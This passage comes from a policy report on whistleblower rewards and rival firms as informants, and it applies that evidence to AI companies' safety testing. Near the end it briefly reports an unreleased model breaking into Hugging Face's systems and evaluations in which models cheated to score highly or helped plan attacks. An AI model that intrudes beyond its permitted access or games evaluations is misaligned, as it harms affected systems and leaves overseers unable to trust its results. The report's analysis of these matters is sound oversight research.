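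In the court files, relators describe how their employers reacted. Of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the company had fired them, and only about 20% reported no retaliation. Companies ignored the complaint in 60% of cases and opened an investigation in 6%. Employees whose companies fixed the problem had less reason to sue, so these figures exaggerate how badly companies respond to complaints in general.

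Online career profiles were available for 89 relators from listed companies. They took 1.1 years on average to find another job. The next job was as good as the old one or better in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. None of the six senior managers in the sample moved straight into an equal or better job, though six people are too few to show much.

To estimate the loss of income, Dey and colleagues matched 86 of these relators with coworkers of similar age and rank at the same company. Without pay records, they compared the median income of the two groups' neighbourhoods. Relators ended up in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or up to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. Relators were also more likely to face court judgments and liens (legal claims on their property), mostly in the first year, but no more likely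 to go bankrupt or get divorced.

The neighbourhood measure could miss much of the damage, because someone whose salary halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss.

The expected reward in the study is about $140,000. This is p × s × F in the reporting rule given earlier, where p is the 18.5% chance of a settlement, s is the relator's share of about 20%, and F is the average settlement of $3.8 million. At $6,500 a year, the loss would take more than 21 years to reach that sum.

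But the $140,000 average includes many relators who receive nothing. On these figures, more than four in five get no reward, and the rest receive about $760,000 on average, after waiting around four years. A few enormous settlements raise that average, so the typical successful relator gets much less. In health care, the median payment is $250,000 (Leder-Luis, 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*).

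The comparison fits ordinary employees best, since $140,000 is nearly three years' pay for the median worker at a listed company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about 14 times that amount at OpenAI. The study covers only people who chose to sue. Employees who expected to lose more than they could win presumably kept quiet, and they would probably have lost more than those who sued.

### Whether companies behave better

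A reward programme that uncovered few frauds could still be worthwhile if the fear of exposure prevented others. Leder-Luis tried to measure this deterrent effect in Medicare, the American health-insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. He chose the four largest groups of successful whistleblower suits that he could trace in Medicare's payment records. Together they had produced $1.9 billion in settlements.

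For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. He looked for other kinds of care, or other hospitals, whose costs had risen in the same way, sometimes at a different time. He shifted these costs in time to line them up with the suspect spending, then blended them so that the mixture closely followed it up to the first lawsuit. His estimate of what the suits saved is the gap between the two after that lawsuit. He counted only the first five years, discounted later savings within them by 10% a year, and subtracted any increase in spending on substitutes.

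| Practice | Settlements | Estimated saving | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.9 |
| Promotion of Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.1 |
| Needless hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million | $1.3 |
| Other needless hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.1 |

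The total saving is $18.9 billion, nearly ten times the settlements, but 92% of it comes from the first row. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis and adds an "outlier payment" for patients who cost far more. Hospitals had found they could qualify for more of these payments by manipulating their cost records. A relator sued the hospital company Tenet in November 2002, when outlier payments were about $500 million a month. The payments then fell by more than half, with declines at other hospitals as well as Tenet.

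The estimate assumes that, without the suits, these payments would have kept rising as fast as before. That is a strong assumption, since the payments were already huge and Medicare might have noticed them anyway. When Leder-Luis instead assumed that spending in all four cases would have stayed level, the total saving fell to $5.56 billion. The formula that hospitals exploited applied only until 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may account for part of the drop in payments. The three cases other than the outlier case saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion.

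Even the lowest estimate is far more than the programme costs the government to run. Leder-Luis calculated that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health-care suits under the Act in 2018. That figure excludes what defendants spent on lawyers. He chose large, successful suits, which account for about 7% of health-care settlements, so his ratio of savings to settlements may not hold for ordinary ones.

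New York offers evidence from outside health care. In 2010 it extended its own False Claims Act to taxes, with rewards of up to 30% of the money recovered. *The deterrence effects of tax whistleblower laws* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) compared companies exposed to the law with similar ones in neighbouring states. *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, a Texas McCombs article, reports that the share of income exposed companies paid in state tax rose by 7.1% on average, and by 34.9% among those that had avoided tax most aggressively. It puts the state's gain at $281 million a year, more than 30 times the cost of enforcement.

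Companies reacted to news of whistleblower cases as well as to the passage of the law. In one case, the telephone company Sprint paid $330 million and the whistleblower received $63 million. But the New York law also protected whistleblowers from retaliation and made companies pay the whistleblowers' legal fees, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from rewards.

The SEC's programme is harder to evaluate because Congress created it for almost all listed companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group. One early study compared company accounts before and after the Dodd-Frank Act and found that abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash nor normal business explains, fell by about 11%. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, cite this as evidence of deterrence. But companies also had other reasons to report more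 cautiously after the financial crisis.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state false-claims laws to build a comparison group. Under some of these laws, a whistleblower can already collect a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company if the state's pension fund owns its shares. Dodd–Frank should therefore have changed less for those companies than for others.

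Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* compares the two groups using a score that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to be misstating them. The newly exposed companies' scores fell by up to 22% after Dodd-Frank. The score measures warning signs rather than proven fraud, so some of the improvement could come from companies tidying accounts that were already honest.

Fear of exposure can apparently reduce tax evasion even when few whistleblowers are paid. In February 2013 Israel's tax authority opened a hotline, offered rewards and advertised both heavily. Spagnolo and Nyreröd report that tax collections then rose significantly in industries with a high risk of evasion, although the authority handled only about 250 reports that year and paid two rewards. The hotline itself brought in very little money, and most of the increase seems to have come from the publicity,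 perhaps because people who were cheating could not know how few of their employees had called.

### The objections to paying

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, advised against rewards. They argued that the American programmes benefited only a few whistleblowers, that there was no evidence the programmes had increased the number or quality of reports, and that such a scheme would be costly to run and could undermine companies' internal channels.

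The economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo have become the main academic defenders of rewards in Europe. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), they complain that "important institutional players" have made claims that lack empirical backing or contradict independent research.

Spagnolo and Nyreröd roughly compare the cost of the SEC's whistleblower office with the sanctions that tips produced. By 2018 the SEC had received about 28,100 tips since its programme began, and whistleblowers' information had led to $1.7 billion in sanctions, or roughly $60,500 per tip. Assuming that the office had 30 staff, all on the agency's highest salary of $265,000, they put its cost at about $2,300 per tip. Even if the SEC would have won 90% of the money without whistleblowers, each tip would still be worth about $6,000.

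The calculation leaves out the cost of the investigators and lawyers who turned the tips into sanctions, which is probably most of the total. It is also out of date, because the SEC now receives almost as many tips in a year as it did in those first eight years. Still, the gap is wide enough that it would remain after substantial corrections, and the estimates for Medicare and New York support the same conclusion.

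The evidence on meritless claims is more mixed than the defenders suggest. The appeals-court study supports them, since higher rewards raised the share of suits that the Justice Department joined. Dyck and colleagues also found that investors' lawsuits against health-care companies were less often frivolous than those against companies in other industries, but this is weak evidence about what whistleblowers do.

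Qui tam suits in general look worse. Of the completed health-care suits that Leder-Luis examined, only 35.7% recovered any money. The number settled each year had stayed at around 75 since 1995, while the number of suits kept growing. Some good cases fail because they cost too much to pursue, and the sums recovered rose enormously over the same period. But defendants have to pay their lawyers even when a suit recovers nothing, and each suit costs the government up to about $244,000, based on 2018 figures.

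There is less evidence that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels. If they did, the share of suits that followed an internal complaint should have fallen after the three court rulings. Dey and colleagues found no fall, and their estimate makes a drop of more than 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Even employees who expected to be paid usually went to their bosses first. The study did not cover complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so a new reward might still divert some of those. Rules that favour internal reporting, such as the SEC's, can reduce this risk.

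Another objection is that people should report wrongdoing from duty, and that payment would drive out that motive. The laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found little sign of this. According to Spagnolo and Nyreröd, rewards worked better when the public could see the harm and judge the whistleblower than when the harm was hidden. Spagnolo helped run the experiment and is hardly neutral, but the appeals-court results agree with it. Higher rewards did not reduce the number of suits, as they would have if they had deterred more people than they attracted.

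In Feldman and Lobel's experiments, offering a small reward sometimes reduced reporting compared with offering none. European governments have tended to offer small rewards. In 2019, Britain's rewards for information about price-fixing cartels were capped at £100,000, and Spagnolo and Nyreröd thought sums of this size unlikely to increase reporting.

In Whistleblower Network News' *Busting the myths of whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd traces some of Europe's resistance to Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which relied heavily on citizens who informed on each other. Many Europeans, he writes, have distrusted paid reporting ever since. The worry is understandable when rewards are for denouncing private people or political opponents, but it applies much less to a reward for showing that a bank or hospital has falsified its accounts. Britain has since become less hostile, and its tax authority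 now runs a reward scheme.

### Dangers with no measurable loss or no broken law

All this evidence comes from wrongdoing that can be measured in money, such as false bills, unpaid taxes and inflated profits. The amount determines the reward and lets economists measure whether the programme works. Many of the dangers that worry people at AI companies can't be measured in money until something goes wrong.

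Even within Medicare, rewards based on past losses are a poor guide to the value of a report. Suppose one hospital stopped a fraud last year after taking $50 million, while another has just begun one that has cost $1 million and would cost $50 million more. With triple damages and a 20% share, a whistleblower could receive $30 million for reporting the first hospital and $600,000 for reporting the second, even though only the second report would prevent a loss.

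Leder-Luis suggests paying whistleblowers partly according to how much their suits save afterwards. That might be feasible for Medicare, whose records show what doctors billed before and after a suit. But if an AI company withdrew a dangerous model because an engineer had reported it, nobody could observe the accidents that would otherwise have happened. There would also be no group of similar models to compare it with, so the reward would have to depend on someone's estimate of the harm avoided.

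Rewards can nevertheless reduce physical danger when the government pays for the dangerous activity. Leder-Luis cites research showing that hospitals performed fewer angioplasties, a procedure to open blocked arteries, when the government investigated them under the False Claims Act. Another study found that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. An unnecessary heart procedure endangers the patient, but the whistleblower can sue because Medicare paid for it.

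The Justice Department has used the Act in a similar way against contractors and grant recipients, including universities, that knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements. Poor security may not yet have cost the government anything, but the contractor took the money after promising better security. If an agency required a safety test in its AI contracts, the Act would also cover a faked test, but only for systems the government buys.

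The Botox case shows a problem with paying rewards only for reports of broken laws. In August 2010 Allergan, the maker of Botox, paid $600 million to settle claims that it had promoted the drug for headaches and other unapproved uses. About two months later the Food and Drug Administration approved it for migraine. The whistleblowers who sued had reported an unlawful practice that soon became partly lawful, and Leder-Luis found no detectable savings to Medicare from their suits. The opposite problem is more likely with AI companies. Lawmakers are still deciding what to forbid, and an employee who reported a danger before it was banned would get no reward.

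Deterrence might carry over to AI better than the payments. The Israeli hotline changed behaviour although the authority paid almost nobody, so an AI programme might not need to pay out much if companies believed that their staff would use it. There is also some evidence that reports have an effect even without rewards. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe a study of companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for reporting fraud, in a period when the law protected such employees but mostly did not pay them. Those companies had fewer accounting irregularities for at least two years afterwards. In both cases, though, the people who feared exposure had broken the law and could expect to be punished. A company with a dangerous but lawful model risks only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers.

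Rewards may also be less effective in the AI industry because it is small. In a laboratory experiment on bribery that Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe, amnesty and rewards strongly deterred corrupt deals between people who met only once, but had a weaker effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Safety researchers at frontier companies work in small teams, and many will meet again at another company.

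A state that offered rewards on its own might also lose some of the work it wanted to monitor. Lee and colleagues found that after New York's tax law, companies that could easily move reduced the number of their sites in the state and kept avoiding as much tax as before. Companies with a lot to lose by moving stayed and paid more. Most American frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, so they would probably stay too, though they could still put their next testing team elsewhere.

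## Rival firms as informants

Companies seldom need a reward to report a competitor, because they gain whenever a cheating rival loses a contract or pays a fine. Often they could not get a reward anyway. The SEC's whistleblower programme excludes companies, according to Temple Law's *Are Corporations the New Whistleblowers?* (2026), and companies have traditionally reported each other through antitrust, intellectual-property and other commercial disputes. How useful their reports are to an authority depends on how much of a rival's business they can see.

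### How competitors find out

A firm that knows what it costs to do a job honestly can tell when a rival's price is too low. *Why External Witnesses Report Organizational Misconduct to Inspectorates* (van Erp and Loyens, 2018) is based on the files of 363 reports to three Dutch inspectorates, for transport and the environment, food and farming, and safety at work, and on interviews with 40 people who had made reports. Outside farming, most reports came from competitors, typically small firms that had lost a contract to a cheaper bid.

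One roofer noticed that the winning firm had left out an electrical earth connection, which saved it about €600. The owner of an asbestos-removal firm bid for a job that needed at least two weeks' work, saw the site still untouched, and found the job finished soon afterwards. Other informants took photographs, checked number plates or heard the offender boast.

Harry Markopolos came to suspect Madoff while working for a competing investment firm that wanted to match Madoff's returns. He concluded that no honest strategy could produce them. AI companies could draw similar inferences. Each knows roughly how long thorough safety testing takes, so it would have grounds for suspicion if a rival released a powerful model very soon after training it.

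*Persuasion in the Political Marketplace*, a 2026 article by Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle in the Strategic Management Journal, describes how firms learn about a rival's plant from employees who change jobs and from outside firms that serve several sites. AI companies often hire each other's researchers, but a researcher who passes on a former employer's secrets may be sued, and so may the new employer.

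Competitors mostly notice what is visible from outside a firm. The Dutch reports concerned everyday offences such as overloaded lorries and missing scaffolding rails, and few competitors reported farmers, whose barns outsiders seldom enter. American evidence suggests that competitors can sometimes spot larger wrongs. Van Erp and Loyens cite the journal version of Dyck and colleagues' fraud study, in which clients and competitors together exposed 6.3% of major frauds, compared with 7% for the SEC.

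### What they can do about it

The easiest step for a rival firm is to tip off an authority. Dutch firms could do so online or by telephone, but they generally never heard what came of their reports because inspectors felt bound to secrecy. One informant vowed never to report again after an inspectorate ignored a dangerous case.

Competitors who reported rivals mostly wanted to stop them from undercutting their prices. But they were also angry at the unfairness, often because they had paid to comply with the same rules, and most reported only offences they considered serious. Many inspectors still distrusted them and thought their motives "purely economic". The inspectors of asbestos removal, however, invited tips and acted on them promptly. In their experience, this brought more reports and made firms more willing to accept inspections.

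American law also allows a company to sue when a competitor's false advertising costs it sales or damages its reputation. An AI company could therefore sue a rival for advertising a safety test that never happened. It would have to prove commercial injury, though, and danger to the public would not count.

A company can bring a qui tam suit, filed on the government's behalf, against a rival that has cheated the government, and collect a share of any money recovered. Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, sued its competitor Sigma for evading import duties on fittings from China. In June 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of about $26 million against Sigma.

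Finally, a company can buy a rival's product, test it and publish the results, which needs no help from an authority or a court.

### Informing on polluters

Agencies normally keep their sources secret, so nobody publishes a list of firms that inform on their rivals. Barber and colleagues therefore looked for signs of informing in fines from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A senior EPA official had told them that some firms report competitors, and press the agency to act, because they dislike paying to comply and then being undersold by firms that do not.

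In their model, the regulator starts with a suspicion, ρ, that a facility is committing a seriously harmful violation. This probability is below one half, and the regulator investigates only if a report raises it to at least one half. A competitor gains V if the regulator fines the facility. Gathering and delivering convincing evidence has a cost, which depends on a parameter ι. Barber and colleagues assume that ι falls as the competitor lobbies the agency more, because officials listen more readily to people they know. The competitor looks for evidence only if

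ρ ≥ ½ × (1 − √(1 − e^(−V/ι)))

Suppose that V is half of ι. The competitor then ignores any rival whom the regulator suspects with a probability below about 19%. If the competitor doubles its lobbying, ι halves and the threshold falls to about 10%. The chance of a report then rises from zero to 12% for a facility under 15% suspicion, and from 36% to 50% for a facility under 30% suspicion.

In this model, only half of rival firms' reports are correct. The regulator requires evidence of only an even chance of guilt, and a competitor that wants its rival punished has no reason to collect more.

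To test the model, Barber and colleagues collected 12 years of data on more than 8,000 facilities owned by 780 listed companies. They recorded whether the EPA had fined each facility at least $10,000 in a given year, how toxic its chemicals were, and how much other companies in its industry had spent on lobbying the EPA over the previous three years. If competitors use their contacts to inform on dangerous rivals, the most toxic facilities should be fined more often when other companies in their industry have lobbied more.

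| Competitors' lobbying of the EPA | Yearly chance of a fine, less toxic facility | Yearly chance of a fine, more toxic facility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| High | 0.8% | 3.8% |

When competitors lobbied heavily, the EPA was almost five times as likely to fine a more toxic facility as a less toxic one, but it was almost equally likely to fine either when they lobbied little. "Heavily" and "little" mean one standard deviation above and below average lobbying, and "more" and "less" toxic are defined the same way.

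Most of that difference comes from the less toxic facilities, whose chance of a fine fell by 1.5 percentage points. The chance for the more toxic ones rose by 0.8 points, which could be random variation (p = 0.09). Barber and colleagues suggest that an agency with limited staff concentrates on the dangerous sites once it has better information. If so, informing helps the agency target its enforcement, but there is no sign that it increases the total number of fines.

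The pattern was about twice as strong for facilities within 50 kilometres of a competitor that lobbied the EPA, and for those that used similar chemicals to the rest of their industry. Either condition makes it easier to understand what a rival is doing. The pattern was also about twice as strong in industries facing growing competition from imports, though this estimate was less precise. More profitable companies seemed somewhat more likely to be targeted, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

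Lobbying by companies in other industries had no such association with fines, which supports the idea that competitors supply relevant information. A company's own lobbying did not reduce its fines either, so the results do not look like simple favouritism. But the researchers never observed a tip, and they describe their findings as associations. Their method accounts for lasting differences between industries or companies, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a new scandal, led the EPA to pay more attention to an industry's most toxic plants and also led companies in that industry to lobby more.

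If the explanation is right, firms inform partly through political contacts, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. A large company with lobbyists can get the regulator to look at a small rival, while the small rival may struggle to be heard. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that better-connected firms may have too much influence over whom the agency pursues.

The Dutch study suggests that small firms can manage without lobbyists when an offence is easy to see. A photograph of a scaffold without railings is convincing no matter who sends it. Contacts probably matter more when the evidence is technical and hidden inside a company, as most evidence about AI models is. A start-up that suspected a large developer of falsifying a test would need an official willing to spend days examining its argument.

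Trade associations can help small firms be heard. The Dutch roofers' association runs a hotline and passes tips to the work-safety inspectorate. But the associations in the study almost always forwarded tips about non-members and dealt with their own members privately.

### Cartels and the first to confess

Cartel members are rival firms with inside evidence of the cartel. Most competition authorities use this by offering leniency to the first member that confesses and cooperates, which then escapes punishment. In a hypothetical example, two firms fix prices. If neither confesses, each makes an extra $30 million but faces a 10% risk that the authority catches them unaided and fines each $100 million, so each gains $20 million on average. If one confesses first, it makes no extra profit and avoids the fine, while its partner is fined $100 million.

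A firm is then better off staying silent only if it thinks the chance of its partner confessing is below about 17%. Leniency works by making the partners doubt each other. If the authority also gave the first firm to confess more than $20 million out of its partner's fine, confessing would be the better choice even for a firm that trusted its partner completely.

According to Spagnolo and Nyreröd, by 2019 no authority had paid a cartel member for informing on the cartel. Spagnolo had shown in theory that such rewards could deter cartels entirely, without any inspections, if fines were large enough. In a laboratory experiment he helped to run, rewards brought prices back to the competitive level, while leniency alone did not. An earlier experiment by other researchers found no clear support for either leniency or rewards.

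American enforcers worried that a firm paid to confess would make a poor witness. Spagnolo and Nyreröd answer that the authority could pay the first firm that confesses, give the second only immunity, and call the second to testify.

AI companies could secretly agree not to hire each other's staff, which would deprive whistleblowers of job offers from rivals. Such agreements normally violate American antitrust law, so leniency for the first company to confess could also help to break them up.

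### AI companies testing each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the other's tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

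Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make improvised bombs, often after a simple request. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of factual accuracy and were more vulnerable to some attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

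The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models gave the public expert evidence that neither company would have been keen to publish about itself. But each company chose its own tests, and Anthropic conceded that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. The tests exposed weaknesses in products on sale but no hidden wrongdoing.

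The arrangement also depended on each firm allowing the other to use its models. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a binding agreement to test each other again. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that under the draft, neither side would keep the other's data. A South Korean news report, SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that it is unclear whether they concluded the agreement and that both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a report that they abandoned it for unknown reasons.

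The draft excluded unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news item *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from 华尔街见闻. It would therefore not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Elon Musk has proposed that rival AI companies examine each other's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reported in July 2026 that he first suggested a regular call between the leading companies to discuss safety. In September he proposed that American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's unreleased models and raise the alarm if necessary. He said his rivals had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

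Ehsan, writing for an investment site, gives two plausible reasons why companies are reluctant to let rivals test their models. A company that can question a rival's model at length can use the answers to train a cheaper copy. A rival's written warning would also be powerful evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and someone came to harm. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability would make such warnings effective, but it also gives companies good reason not to invite them. A law requiring every developer to accept such tests would remove the advantage of refusing.

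Leading companies have also begun to cooperate in ways that could weaken their rivalry. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. Such cooperation has legal risks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust suit by four consumers, who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow down AI. The suit concerns the pace of development, but it may make companies' lawyers more wary of any joint arrangement, including one for testing.

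### Accusations and lawsuits between AI companies

When AI companies have accused each other publicly, they have usually complained of harm to themselves. In September 2025 Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic argued that copied models might lack safeguards against misuse, which gave the public some interest in the accusation, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in protecting its product.

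One exception came in July 2025, when two employees of rival firms, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests. Their criticism concerned the public's safety and may have had some effect, since xAI published a report the following month. But anyone could see that the report was missing. No rival in these cases uncovered a danger that a company had deliberately hidden, like the cyberattack results in Bullock and Arnold's imaginary example.

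### False reports, hostile lawsuits and silence

A competitor may exaggerate a rival's offences or report only the rivals it most wants to hurt. An authority can reduce false reports by demanding stronger evidence. If the regulator in Barber and colleagues' model investigated only when a report made guilt at least 80% likely, at least 80% of reports would be correct, but there would be fewer of them. If the regulator initially thought a facility was 30% likely to be guilty, a competitor could report it at most 37.5% of the time, even if evidence cost nothing, compared with 60% under the original rule.

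Selective reporting is harder to prevent, because every report may be true. Routine inspections help, since they also reach companies that no competitor has reported. The EPA inspects large facilities every one to two years and small ones about every five. No American agency has a similar schedule for frontier AI companies, so an authority that relied on rivals' tips would mostly learn about the companies that rivals chose to report. Van Erp and Loyens recommend judging what a report contains separately from who sent it, which would also stop inspectors from dismissing good evidence because a competitor supplied it.

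Lawsuits can do harm even when they fail, because a large developer can afford years of litigation that a start-up cannot. American antitrust law can punish a company that brings a baseless suit to obstruct a competitor, but not if the claim was at least arguable. Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs would discourage more of these suits, though it would also deter small firms with good claims. Trade-secret suits like xAI's could also make companies less willing to hire a competitor's whistleblower.

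The biggest problem with relying on rival AI firms as informants is probably that they will stay silent. Firms may keep quiet because they engage in the same misconduct, or because they do business with the rival and fear losing work. Inspectors and trade associations told Van Erp and Loyens about this fear, and the two also learned of threats and slashed tyres in the taxi trade. The large AI companies also have investors in common. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and has a stake in Anthropic, so it would lose money if either seriously damaged the other.

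Authorities could adapt cartel leniency to cases where companies commit the same misconduct without having agreed to. The first AI developer to report its own unlawful practice, with evidence that others did the same, would escape the penalty. As with cartels, this would work only if the penalty were large, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small.

Another answer is to let neutral outsiders do the testing. Gray Swan, a start-up that says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, published a comparison of many companies' models in December 2026. One test measured how often models cheated to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan showed a modest sign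 of independence by ranking an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, even though it had developed other tests with the chip maker.

Such testers see only released models, while most safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed in principle to let outside evaluators work on their premises. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared, among other things, that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The companies were considering having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

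Anthropic said that returning evaluators now decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted only confidential information. The details that a company most wants to keep from competitors are sometimes the ones that show how dangerous a model is. Even with evaluators, the public may still depend on an employee to reveal what a company has redacted.

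## When competition weakens restraint

Competition gives companies a reason to expose their rivals, but also a reason to hide things from them. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. Anthropic may be sincere, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

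Competition also affects how much misconduct there is to expose. If customers prefer a lenient supplier, or if the first company to release a product wins the market, a careful firm loses business to a careless one.

### Two firms and a safety test

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth $200 million in profit. Each can test its new model thoroughly, at a cost of $20 million, or skip the test and release sooner. If both make the same choice, each gets $100 million. If only one skips, it gets $140 million and the other gets $60 million. Skipping also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would drive away both companies' customers, so each untested model costs each company $30 million on average.

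| | Company B tests | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A earns $80 million, B $80 million | A earns $10 million, B $110 million |
| **Company A skips** | A earns $110 million, B $10 million | A earns $40 million, B $40 million |

Each firm earns $30 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and earn $40 million each, although they would earn $80 million each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out any harm to the public, which would add to the losses from skipping.

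The next table shows what one company earns under different rules.

| Rule | Rival tests: earnings from testing / skipping | Rival skips: earnings from testing / skipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m / $110m | $10m / $40m | Both skip |
| Certain fine of $1 million | $80m / $109m | $10m / $39m | Both skip |
| Fine that averages $40 million | $80m / $70m | $10m / $0 | Both test |
| Same release date for both | $80m / $70m | $50m / $40m | Both test |

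A fine works only if companies that skip precautions lose more than $30 million on average. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $120 million. If whistleblowers and rivals raise that to three in four, any fine above $40 million is enough. The $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 would be too small even if the authorities caught every offender.

If both companies release on the same date, neither can win customers by releasing first. Skipping the test would then save a company $20 million but lose it $30 million through accidents, so it has reason to test even if no one would detect a skipped test. A company that expected to lose less than $20 million through accidents would still skip the test.

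Companies that expect to compete for years might restrain themselves. Suppose two companies each keep testing only as long as the other does. If one skipped testing, it would gain $30 million that year but lose $40 million in every later year, because its rival would stop testing too. This threat deters skipping only if the rival would find out, so exposure can support restraint even without a regulator.

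### Emissions tests and credit ratings

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how competition can spread misconduct without making anyone greedier. His examples include child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings. If employing children cuts costs, the factories that do it can charge less. This lowers prices and reduces the incomes of owners who refuse to employ children. Refusing then costs those owners a larger share of their income, so fewer are willing to do it.

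Shleifer also expected competition to improve ethical behaviour in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. That is less reassuring when a single release could do great harm before this improvement happens.

Vehicle-emissions testing is a good place to look for this effect, because drivers want to pass and the pollution from a wrongly passed car mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities, reports that facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates, although such leniency is illegal. These facilities were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues argue that the problem is worst where rules restrict price competition, since leniency is then one of the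 few ways to attract customers.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, took a substantial share of it. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time to study how its growth affected the other two agencies' ratings.

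As competition increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also predicted defaults less well, which should not have happened if borrowers had simply become safer. They also agreed less closely with bond yields, the returns that investors demand for taking a risk. Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations but do not settle on one.

In both markets, the supplier sells a verdict to the person it is judging. Outside evaluators of AI models might do the same, though AI developers don't. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, competing evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient as the emissions stations. A public body could remove much of that pressure by assigning the evaluators.

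The closest evidence on ordinary firms is still Ioannidis's laboratory experiment, in which managers broke the law more often when their firms competed.

### When competition does less harm

However, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show mathematically in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition need not weaken the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. They warn against condemning markets wholesale.

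A hypothetical garage shows how this could happen. If leniency wins it 10 extra customers, each worth $20 in profit, it gains $200 by cheating. More competition might double the number of customers who would switch to a lenient garage but also halve the profit on each to $10, so the garage would still gain $200. If the law fixed the price, the profit on each customer would stay at $20 and the gain would double to $400. This fits the finding that leniency is a particular problem where garages cannot compete on price.

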